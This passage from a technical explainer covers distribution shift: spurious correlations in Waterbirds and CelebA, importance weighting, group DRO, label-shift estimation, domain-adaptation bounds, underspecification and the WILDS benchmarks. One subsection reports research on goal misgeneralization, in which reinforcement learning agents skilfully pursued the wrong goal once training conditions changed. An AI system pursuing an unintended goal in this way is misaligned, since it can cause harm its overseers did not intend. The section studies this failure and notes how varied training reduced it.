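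To study this, Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, appeared on water, and 95% of landbirds appeared on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. In the test pictures, each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds.

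A rule that used only the background would be 95% accurate in the training proportions, 50% accurate if birds and backgrounds were paired at random, and 5% accurate if the pairing were reversed. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained did somewhat better than this rule. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% with the groups weighted by their training shares, but it was only 60.0% accurate on its worst group.

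The same pattern appeared in two other datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task was to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and a model can use words like "never" as a shortcut because they are common in the contradictory examples. Average accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

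The training accuracies suggest that the network learned the common pattern first and memorized the exceptions later. After one pass through the Waterbirds data, it correctly classified 86.2% of the training pictures but only 7.1% of those in its worst group. After 300 passes, it classified all of them correctly. What it memorized from a few dozen pictures apparently carried over only partly to new ones.

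The gap in Waterbirds comes largely from what the model learned to rely on, so changing how it learns could close much of that gap. A pelican is no harder to recognize in a forest than on a lake. In the cataract example, however, the model might remain weak on blurred photographs whatever the training mix, because a blurred photograph is hard for any observer to interpret.

### Importance weighting and its price

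The obvious remedy is to count the rare cases more heavily. The density ratio from the discussion of overlap does this for inputs, and the same identity holds for whole cases:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell], \qquad w = \frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}.$$

Most of the ratio of joint probabilities cancels, so weighting a photograph doesn't require computing the joint probability of the image and its label. Under subpopulation shift, a case from group $g$ has probability $q_g\,p(x,y\mid g)$ in deployment and $p_g\,p(x,y\mid g)$ in training, so its weight is $q_g/p_g$. The same kind of cancellation leaves a weight of $q(y)/p(y)$ under label shift and $q(x)/p(x)$ under covariate shift.

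In 2000, Shimodaira proposed using such weights in training to minimize an estimate of the deployment loss. This helps when the model is too simple for the task. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. The line can't match the whole curve, so the weights determine where the errors fall. Shimodaira also showed that weighting may make no difference when the model can represent the true relation, because ordinary fitting is already the best choice with enough data.

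Weights also make estimates less precise. Suppose the losses on $n$ held-out cases are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. Their plain average has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

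Take 1,000 cases, of which 900 are from group A and 100 from group B, and suppose the two groups will be equally common in deployment. The weights are 0.556 and 5. They add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/2,778, or 360. If group B had only ten cases, each would have a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be about 40. In general, a group with share $p$ leaves $4p(1-p)n$ effective cases when the target is an equal split. Hoeffding's inequality holds for the weighted average with $n_{\text{eff}}$ in place of $n$, which gives these margins of error:

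| Group B in training | Weight of each B case | Effective cases | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 100 of 1,000 | 5 | 360 | 7.2 points |
| 10 of 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 22 points |
| 1 of 1,000 | 500 | 4 | 68 points |
| none | undefined | 0 | no estimate |

The formula for $R_Q$ is correct in every row except the fifth, but the estimate is already useless in the fourth, because a single mislabelled case out of ten moves the estimated accuracy by five points.

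It can therefore make sense to leave some of the bias in place. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) say that a biased model trained without weights may be better than an unbiased one with high variance. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) is part of recent work on choosing the best weights for a limited sample.

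### Estimating the new class frequencies

Calculating any of these weights requires knowing the deployment proportions. A clinic can read its patients' ages from the appointment book, but it can't know how many have the disease until specialists have examined them. Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia model trained on X-rays when 0.1% of patients had the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, then 5% in January. The true rate in January is probably not 5%, because the model makes mistakes.

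Their method estimates the true rate from the model's answers alone, provided the change is a label shift. If diseased lungs look the same in January as in August, the model will flag the same fraction of them, and likewise for healthy lungs. Writing $\hat y$ for the model's answer,

$$q(\hat y = i) = \sum_j p(\hat y = i \mid y = j)\,q(y = j).$$

The left-hand side comes from counting the model's answers in deployment. The conditional probabilities come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class on held-out data. Only the new class frequencies $q(y=j)$ are unknown, and there is one equation for each class.

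Suppose the retinopathy model flags 90% of diseased eyes and 5% of healthy ones at the hospital, and 22% of the patients at a clinic. If the clinic's disease rate is $\pi$, then $0.9\pi + 0.05(1-\pi) = 0.22$, so $\pi$ is 20%. This estimate doesn't require diagnosing any patients at the clinic. If the hospital's disease rate is 10%, the weights are 2 for diseased patients and 0.89 for healthy ones.

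This works even if the model is inaccurate or uncalibrated, as long as every class occurs in the training data and the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the model flags diseased and healthy eyes at different rates. A poor model makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. If it flagged 60% of diseased eyes and 50% of healthy ones, an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged patients would become an error of ten points in the disease rate, compared with 1.2 points for the better model. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the error that also grows with the size of the true weights, so a large shift is harder to estimate as well as to correct.

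The method gives a wrong answer when the change isn't a label shift. Suppose the clinic's disease rate is 10%, as at the hospital, but its camera causes the model to flag 10% of healthy eyes instead of 5%. The model then flags 18% of patients, and the equation gives a disease rate of 15%. To detect this, Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the training inputs by the estimated ratios and testing whether they now resemble the new inputs.

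They simulated label shifts in handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, estimated the weights and retrained the model with them, which improved its predictions. It matters that they trained the CIFAR-10 model for only ten epochs, or passes through the data.

### Why weights fade in large networks

Byrd and Lipton trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 pictures of each, and weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how often a network classified images as dogs. The effect then faded, and for most ratios the results eventually became indistinguishable from those of unweighted training.

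They also found that, on an average test picture, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weights but different random starting points. The comparison is a little uneven because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness. Even so, it suggests that very large changes in the weights affected the labels no more than the random starting point did.

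A large network can fit every training case, which leaves no trade-off between cases for importance weights to change. If the loss on each case is close to zero, so is any weighted sum of those losses. Which of the many perfect fits the network reaches depends on the details of training. For linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate, earlier theory shows that standard training approaches the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest points on either side. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weights can't move that boundary. Giving a point a weight of 5 is the same as putting five copies of it in the same place, and the widest gap depends only on where the points are.

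Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, provide a formal analysis of the fading effect, and *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) covers weights that change during training. This is a separate problem from the high variance of large weights. (*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* cites Byrd and Lipton for the variance problem, but their finding is that the weights stop having an effect.)

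An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of the effect of weighting the loss, but the strength of the correction then depended on the size of the penalty, which has no connection to the shift. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help. Leaving out part of one class made the network choose the larger class more often, and weighting the loss did not undo this. Weighting also keeps an effect if training stops early. Some CIFAR-10 networks needed up to 200 epochs before their test accuracy settled, so the gains that Lipton and colleagues found after ten may have depended on stopping there. People usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but Byrd and Lipton's most heavily weighted BERT models took more than 100 to settle. Weighting may therefore matter more in ordinary fine-tuning than the long-run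 result suggests.

### Training for the worst group

Weighting aims at one particular mix. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) is for developers who don't know which mix to expect. It looks for the model whose largest group loss is as small as possible:

$$\min_f \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of cases in group $g$. In the algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues use, each group has a weight that rises while the model's loss on that group is high. The developers need group labels for the training data but not in deployment.

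Group DRO can also fail when a network fits every training case, because the largest group loss is already near zero. With the usual settings, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as with standard training, but on Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

Sagawa and colleagues then prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by using a much stronger L2 penalty or stopping training early. This made standard training worse, because a network that can't memorize every example fails on the rare ones first. With the strong penalty, networks given standard training classified only 21.3% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly, compared with 84.6% for those trained with group DRO. With a strong penalty on CelebA, the figures were 37.8% and 86.7%.

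They also searched over penalties and stopping times for each method, and included one that samples all groups equally often, which is a form of importance weighting. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Standard training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0%, 63.7% | 95.1%, 88.0% | 93.5%, 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9%, 47.8% | 92.9%, 83.3% | 92.9%, 88.9% |
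| MultiNLI | 82.8%, 66.4% | 81.2%, 64.8% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling accounts for most of the improvement if training stops at the right time. It failed on MultiNLI, where it apparently gave the rare group too much weight and hurt performance on the others. Group DRO improved accuracy on the worst group in all three datasets but lowered average accuracy by one to four points.

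These results depend on knowing the groups, though approximate groups can be good enough. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was still 78.9%. The Waterbirds validation set was also unusually helpful because it contained as many waterbirds on land as on water. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that choosing settings would be harder if the validation set had the same imbalance as the training data.

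### Changing the loss or only the last layer

Wang and colleagues argue that weighting training cases has little effect on large networks because of the loss function. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, shrinks roughly like $e^{-z}$, where the margin $z$ measures how far a case is on the correct side of the boundary. A weight of 5 changes this to $5e^{-z} \approx e^{-(z-1.6)}$, so the case needs a margin 1.6 larger to reach the same loss. Training keeps increasing all the margins, so an extra 1.6 soon becomes negligible. If the loss shrinks like $1/z$ instead, the case needs a margin five times as large, and that ratio stays the same however long training continues.

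Wang and colleagues tested such a loss on networks that fit their training data perfectly. They used two datasets, one of cats and dogs with ten times as many cats, and a small part of CelebA with 33 pictures in the rarest group. Accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy. This refutes the idea that weighting can't work in large networks, but it is weaker evidence that developers should switch to the new loss. Discarding examples from the common groups was also a strong competitor. Another method scored 58.6% on cats and dogs with its published settings. When Wang and colleagues tuned it more thoroughly, it gained about ten points and slightly outperformed their own method.

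Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network in the standard way, then retrain only its last layer on a subset with equal numbers of pictures from each group. The last layer combines the features that the earlier layers compute. If those features include the bird's shape as well as the background, retraining can shift reliance from the background to the shape without relearning either feature. The method balances the groups by leaving pictures out, which Byrd and Lipton had suggested as a possible alternative to weighting.

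*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to weight the loss when retraining the last layer. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) studies the similar setting of a simple classifier trained on fixed features. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes a variant that needs no group labels for the training data and gives more weight to examples on which the original network did poorly. These may include mislabelled examples as well as rare ones, and the paper addresses both problems together. *ProME* (2026) also needs no group labels for training, but it uses them in the validation set to choose a model.

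*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 algorithms for handling subpopulation shift on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. The algorithms helped with some types of shift and not others. Choosing models by their accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, worked surprisingly well. Improving worst-group accuracy could make other important measures worse, though not all of them. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026), the plain average of group accuracies rose together with worst-group accuracy.

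All of these methods also assume that the cases within each group stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested that assumption by changing the mix of species within the rare group in Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods. After a similar change to CelebA, one method fell by about 34.7%, although it had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data. When the rare group has only 56 training pictures, some species may appear in only one or two, so changing the proportions within the group can test the network on birds it was barely trained on.

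## Inputs from outside the training data

Getting even the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land wrong raises a network's training loss, but its answers on a kind of input that never occurs in training have no effect on that loss. If two models agree on every input to which $P$ gives weight, they have the same expected loss under $P$, and no amount of further data from $P$ will distinguish them. They can still disagree on every input outside the support of $P$.

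### What training leaves open

If a model is trained to learn $y = x$ from positive numbers only, the functions $x$ and $|x|$ both fit the training data perfectly, but at $-3$ they give $-3$ and $3$ respectively. A real model's output there depends on its design. A straight line fitted to the data gives $-3$, while the nearest-neighbour rule returns the output for the smallest training number, which is just above 0.

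In a neural network, chance can settle the answer. Take one hidden layer of units, each of which multiplies $x$ by a weight and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i \max(0,\, w_i x).$$

When $x$ is positive, a unit with a negative $w_i$ outputs zero. Small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so training on positive inputs doesn't change them. But when $x$ is negative, these are the only active units, so $f(-3)$ depends on the random starting weights. Adding an L2 penalty shrinks these weights during training, which pulls $f(-3)$ towards 0. Developers usually choose such a penalty for its effect on the validation score, which is computed without any negative inputs.

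*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two unknowns. In a standard epidemic model, $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. A $\beta$ of 0.3 with $D = 5$ gives a growth rate of 0.1 a day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.15 with $D = 20$, but at the peak 6% of the population is infected in the first case and 30% in the second.

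When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to early simulated data, the forecast peaks could differ by orders of magnitude depending on the value of $D$ at which fitting started. More case counts from the same early weeks would hardly help, so epidemiologists solve the problem with another kind of information, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) draws the same conclusion for machine learning in general, arguing that ordinary training can't guarantee good answers on OOD inputs, so developers have to add knowledge about the particular task.

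### The Ben-David bound

One can still guarantee something by limiting which models are allowed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a fixed class $\mathcal{H}$ of models that choose between two labels. For every model $f$ in the class,

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

The term $R_P(f)$ is the ordinary error rate, which a held-out set measures. The middle term is a divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions of inputs are:

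$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) = \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \Big|\Pr_{P}[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_{Q}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|.$$

For each pair of models in the class, this compares how often they disagree in training with how often they disagree in deployment, and then takes the largest difference. Estimating it requires no labels. The last term is the combined error of the single best model for both distributions:

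$$\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \big[R_P(h) + R_Q(h)\big].$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be that best model. In deployment, $f$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $R_Q(f)$ is at most $R_Q(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement under $Q$. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement under $P$ by at most the divergence term. Under $P$, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $R_P(f) + R_P(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

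Suppose a model has an error rate of 6% at the hospital, the divergence term for a clinic is 0.10 and $\lambda$ is 3%. Its error rate at the clinic is then at most 19%.

The bound becomes useless when the class is flexible and the new inputs lie outside the support. A flexible class contains two models that agree on all the old images and disagree on all the new ones, which is the situation at the start of this section. If every image at the clinic comes from the new scanner, the divergence term is 1 and the bound on the error rate exceeds 100%. If 20% of the images come from the new scanner, the term is at least 0.20, about the width of the accuracy range calculated earlier for such a clinic. A simpler class can have a smaller divergence, but perhaps only by excluding the models that do well on both distributions.

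Sampling error can also swamp it. When developers estimate the divergence from $m$ unlabelled inputs of each kind, Ben-David and colleagues add a term

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $1-\delta$ is the probability with which the bound holds, and $v$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. For $v = 10$ and 95% probability, this adds 57 percentage points with 10,000 inputs of each kind and 7 points with a million. Networks that classify photographs have a far larger $v$. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes another practical obstacle, that the divergence requires finding the worst pair of models in the whole class.

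Even a perfect estimate of the divergence leaves $\lambda$ unknown. $\lambda$ is zero if the correct answers follow one rule under both distributions and the class contains that rule. But as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out, checking this usually takes some labelled data from the new distribution. Without such data, a team has to assume that $\lambda$ is small, and any guarantee depends heavily on that assumption. A bound above 100% means only that these quantities don't rule out failure, not that the model is predicted to fail.

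### Known labels and new classes

The correct label for a scanner image of a diabetic eye is one of the model's possible outputs. Some model presumably classifies camera and scanner images equally well, so $\lambda$ can be small and the difficulty is finding that model. The same is true for a tissue slide from a new hospital or a photograph spoiled by rain.

A new-class input is one whose correct label is not on the model's list, as in the earlier example of a disease without a label. Every answer the model gives for it is wrong, so if 5% of a clinic's patients have such a disease, $\lambda$ is at least 5%. Training on data from more hospitals doesn't change this unless someone adds the label.

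The two kinds of input also call for opposite responses. A clinic wants the model to diagnose the scanner image as usual and to give no diagnosis for the unknown disease. Tamang and colleagues organize their survey around the distinction between methods that generalize to unfamiliar inputs and methods that reject them, and argue that a usable model needs both abilities. A model that learns to ignore everything unusual about an image may do well on the scanner's images but miss the signs of a new disease.

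### New hospitals and new cameras

Besides the online comments described earlier, *WILDS* includes tests in which the labels are familiar but the data come from a new source. In Camelyon17, the model classifies small squares cut from microscope images of lymph nodes by whether the centre contains breast-cancer tissue. The dataset has about 450,000 squares from 50 slides at five Dutch hospitals. Half contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

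Networks trained on three of the hospitals were 93.2% accurate on held-out squares from those hospitals, 84.9% accurate at a fourth hospital, and 70.3% accurate at a fifth, whose slides looked least like the others. The held-out squares came from the same 30 slides as the training squares, so the 93.2% is slightly inflated and doesn't estimate accuracy on new patients at the first three hospitals.

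The fifth hospital's slides might also be harder to classify. *WILDS* checked this by moving one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set and testing on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so about 12 points of the loss came from the hospital being unfamiliar. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and earlier work on similar data identified this as the main source of variation. On one variant of the dataset, methods that alter the colours of the training images closed the accuracy gap.

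The iWildCam dataset consists of photographs from motion-triggered cameras, with 182 possible labels, one of which is "empty". Models trained on 243 cameras were 75.7% accurate on other days at the same cameras and 71.6% accurate at 48 new cameras. Plain accuracy hides most of the damage, because about a third of all the photographs are empty and a few common species fill many of the others. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into one score for each label and then averages the labels equally, so the rarest species counts as much as the most common one. It fell from 47.0 to 31.0. (The two test sets don't contain exactly the same species, which accounts for some of the variation in this score.)

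*WILDS* suggests that the models had learned which animals to expect against which backgrounds, a shortcut like the Waterbirds network's. It also removed every test photograph of a species missing from the training data, but a camera in a new forest may photograph such species. If 5% of its photographs showed them and the model did as well as before on the rest, accuracy would fall from 71.6% to 68%.

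Unfamiliar inputs can also create differences in accuracy between groups, even if the old data show none. In one *WILDS* task, models that classified land use in satellite pictures did about equally well across regions of the world on pictures from the training period, but their accuracy varied by region on later pictures. Reweighting the old group accuracies, as in the cataract example, would not have revealed this because the accuracies themselves changed.

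None of this shows how common such losses are. *WILDS* includes datasets selected for their large performance drops and omits others, including several shifts in product and restaurant reviews that reduced accuracy only slightly.

### Equal scores and unequal failures

Training a network twice, changing only the random seed, usually produces two models with nearly the same validation score. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They tested whether such models also behave alike on other kinds of data.

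They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other pictures, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. They then tested both groups on artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy and the standard deviation across copies:

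| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Scores on ordinary pictures did not reliably indicate which copies would do best on the corrupted ones. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16% of ordinary pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures.

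The choice of random seed still explains little of the drop in accuracy. Average accuracy was 56 points lower on pixelated pictures than on ordinary ones, while the standard deviation across seeds on pixelated pictures was only 2.4 points. The copies mostly failed together, presumably because they shared an architecture, training method and dataset. D'Amour and colleagues describe their test as conservative because changing the seed produces only a few of the models that would have scored equally well.

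They repeated the experiment with a real retinopathy model, which they fine-tuned ten times from different random starting points. They scored each copy by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random diseased eye a higher score than a random healthy one. The scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The test set for the new camera had only 287 images, but sampling noise alone was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one, so a hospital could not have told them apart by checking their calibration on the familiar cameras.

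Linear models can have this problem too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a model can use one in place of another with almost no effect on its accuracy. The models differed in which variants they used but did about equally well on the mostly British population in the training data. Their accuracy varied widely on people from other backgrounds, and its rank correlation with accuracy on the British test set was only 0.135.

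*WILDS* found less divergence between training runs. Excluding two datasets whose scores depend on small groups, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.0 points on familiar sources and 2.6 on new ones. The training data come from several sources, and the developers chose settings on a validation set from yet another source, which may have ruled out some models that would have diverged. In Camelyon17, though, accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten runs. Some runs did well at every hospital, but they couldn't be reliably identified from the training and validation data.

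### Goal misgeneralization

A system that takes actions rather than labelling pictures can keep its skills on unfamiliar inputs but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent must get past obstacles and monsters, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level.

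"Get the coin" and "get to the end" therefore led to the same moves in every training level, so the reward could not favour either goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding monsters competently. The objects in these levels were all familiar, but their arrangement lay outside the support of the training data, as with the red squares and yellow ellipses described earlier.

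In another of their games, agents collected keys and used them to open chests for a reward. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so taking every key was sensible. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure can be worse than a loss of skill, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can reach harmful situations that a clumsy agent never would. It is debatable whether the CoinRun agents learned a "goal", since a plain habit of moving right would look much the same, and a test that measures only how often the agent finishes its training levels can't distinguish the two. In either case, moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less frequent.

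### Training on several domains

Moving the coin is an example of a more general strategy of varying in training whatever might vary in use. Suppose developers have data from several hospitals. A feature that predicts cancer at all of them, such as the shape of the cells, seems more likely to work at a new hospital than a feature that predicts it at only one, such as a shade of stain. Researchers call each source a domain, and they call the attempt to do well on domains missing from the training data "domain generalization". Tamang and colleagues distinguish it from domain adaptation, in which developers also have unlabelled inputs from the new domain.

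Many of the methods are designed to shrink the divergence term in the Ben-David bound. Ben-David and colleagues showed that this kind of divergence can be estimated by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains how this became a training method. One network computes features, a second predicts from them which domain an image came from, and the first learns features that make the second fail. According to the paper, the bound does not precisely justify this procedure.

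This can fail in a simple way. Suppose half the images from each of two hospitals show tumours, and the network gives one hospital's tumours the same features as the other's healthy tissue, and vice versa. The second network can't tell the hospitals apart, so the divergence is zero. But any classifier that is right about one hospital's images is wrong about the other's, so $\lambda$ is 1. Training would expose the mistake only if there were labels from both hospitals.

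*WILDS* compared ordinary training with three alternatives. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the averages and covariances of the features. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain. Group DRO, here with domains in place of groups, minimizes the loss on the worst domain. These are the scores on new domains, with higher being better:

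| Task (measure) | Ordinary | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital (accuracy) | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals, new cameras (macro F1) | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Treated cells, new laboratory batches (accuracy) | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Molecules, new structures (average precision) | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Land use, later years (accuracy in worst region) | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

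Only CORAL on the animal photographs did better than ordinary training, by less than two points. The tumour results suggest that one reason is the small number of training hospitals. However many squares each hospital supplies, a method has only three hospitals from which to learn how hospitals differ. At the fourth hospital, which the developers used for choosing settings, CORAL and IRM both scored 86.2%, against 84.9% for ordinary training. At the fifth, both did worse than ordinary training.

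Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) had reached a similar result in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They compared published methods on seven image datasets, using the same network and tuning effort for each, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the best of them. Much of the progress in earlier papers had apparently come from weak baselines and inconsistent ways of choosing settings. They argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because nobody has labelled data from the new domain to guide the choice.

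The two comparisons give conflicting evidence about that rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results when they chose models on held-out data from the training domains than when they set aside a whole domain. In *WILDS*, using a separate domain worked as well or better. *WILDS* suggests this may be because its datasets tend to have many more domains, and more similar ones. Setting aside one of 243 cameras removes little of the variation a model could learn from, whereas setting aside the cartoons from a collection of photographs, cartoons and sketches removes a large part of it.

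A few labels from the new domain can be worth more than any of these methods, as the single slide from the fifth hospital showed. Ben-David and colleagues analyse how to combine a small labelled sample from $Q$ with a large one from $P$, by minimizing

$$\alpha R_Q(f) + (1-\alpha)R_P(f)$$

with each error estimated from its sample. This mixture differs from the deployment error by at most $(1-\alpha)\big(\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda\big)$. Raising $\alpha$ therefore reduces the harm from the old data being different, but relies more heavily on a small and noisy sample. In their experiments on classifying the sentiment of texts, intermediate values of $\alpha$ did better than using either sample alone.

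### Starting from pretrained models

Pretraining on very large collections has improved accuracy on new domains more than the special training methods in these comparisons. BiT, for example, was 36 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on pixelated pictures, although its copies still varied more on those than on ordinary pictures. But broader training data also make it harder to say which inputs are unfamiliar. A sketch of a dog is outside the support of the training data for a network trained only on photographs, but well inside it for one trained on much of the public web.

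*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) tested domain generalization methods on models pretrained on pictures paired with text. It divided the standard test pictures by how closely the pretrained model already matched each one with the name of its class. Recent methods did very well on the pictures that matched closely, but every method tested struggled on the rest. Much of the apparent progress on new domains therefore depends on what the models learned before domain generalization training began.

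*LAION-C* (2025) raises the same doubt about corrupted pictures, since web collections contain many blurred and compressed images. It introduces six kinds of distortion designed to be absent from those collections. These were hard for current models, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. Matching people on these distortions is better evidence of extrapolation than a high score on blurred photographs, provided the distortions really are absent from the models' training data.

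## Finding which kind of change caused a drop

Reweighting, new labels and data from new sources each suit a different kind of shift, but a drop in accuracy looks the same whichever kind caused it. A clinic where the retinopathy model scores ten points below its validation result can't tell from that figure whether it has more cataract patients, a different diagnostic guideline, an unfamiliar scanner or all three. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), which divides such a drop into parts that point to different remedies. The method needs labelled cases from both the training and the deployment distribution, and is meant for teams that have enough new labels to measure the drop but too few to train a new model.

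### A mix of inputs that both populations share

Let $L_P(x)$ be the model's average loss on input $x$ when the correct answers follow the training distribution, and $L_Q(x)$ its average loss when they follow the deployment distribution. The two can differ only if the correct answers for $x$ have changed. Measuring the effect of that change alone requires averaging both losses over the same mix of inputs. The mix can contain only inputs that occur in both populations, because $L_P(x)$ is undefined for an image from a scanner that the training hospital never used.

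Cai and colleagues construct such a mix, the shared distribution $S$, with density

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

This is high where $p$ and $q$ are both high, and zero where either is zero. The drop then splits into three parts:

$$R_Q(f) - R_P(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[L_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[L_P]}_{\text{harder familiar cases}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q - L_P]}_{\text{changed answers}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[L_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[L_Q]}_{\text{rare or unseen cases}}.$$

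The averages over $S$ cancel when the parts are added, so the parts always sum to the whole drop.

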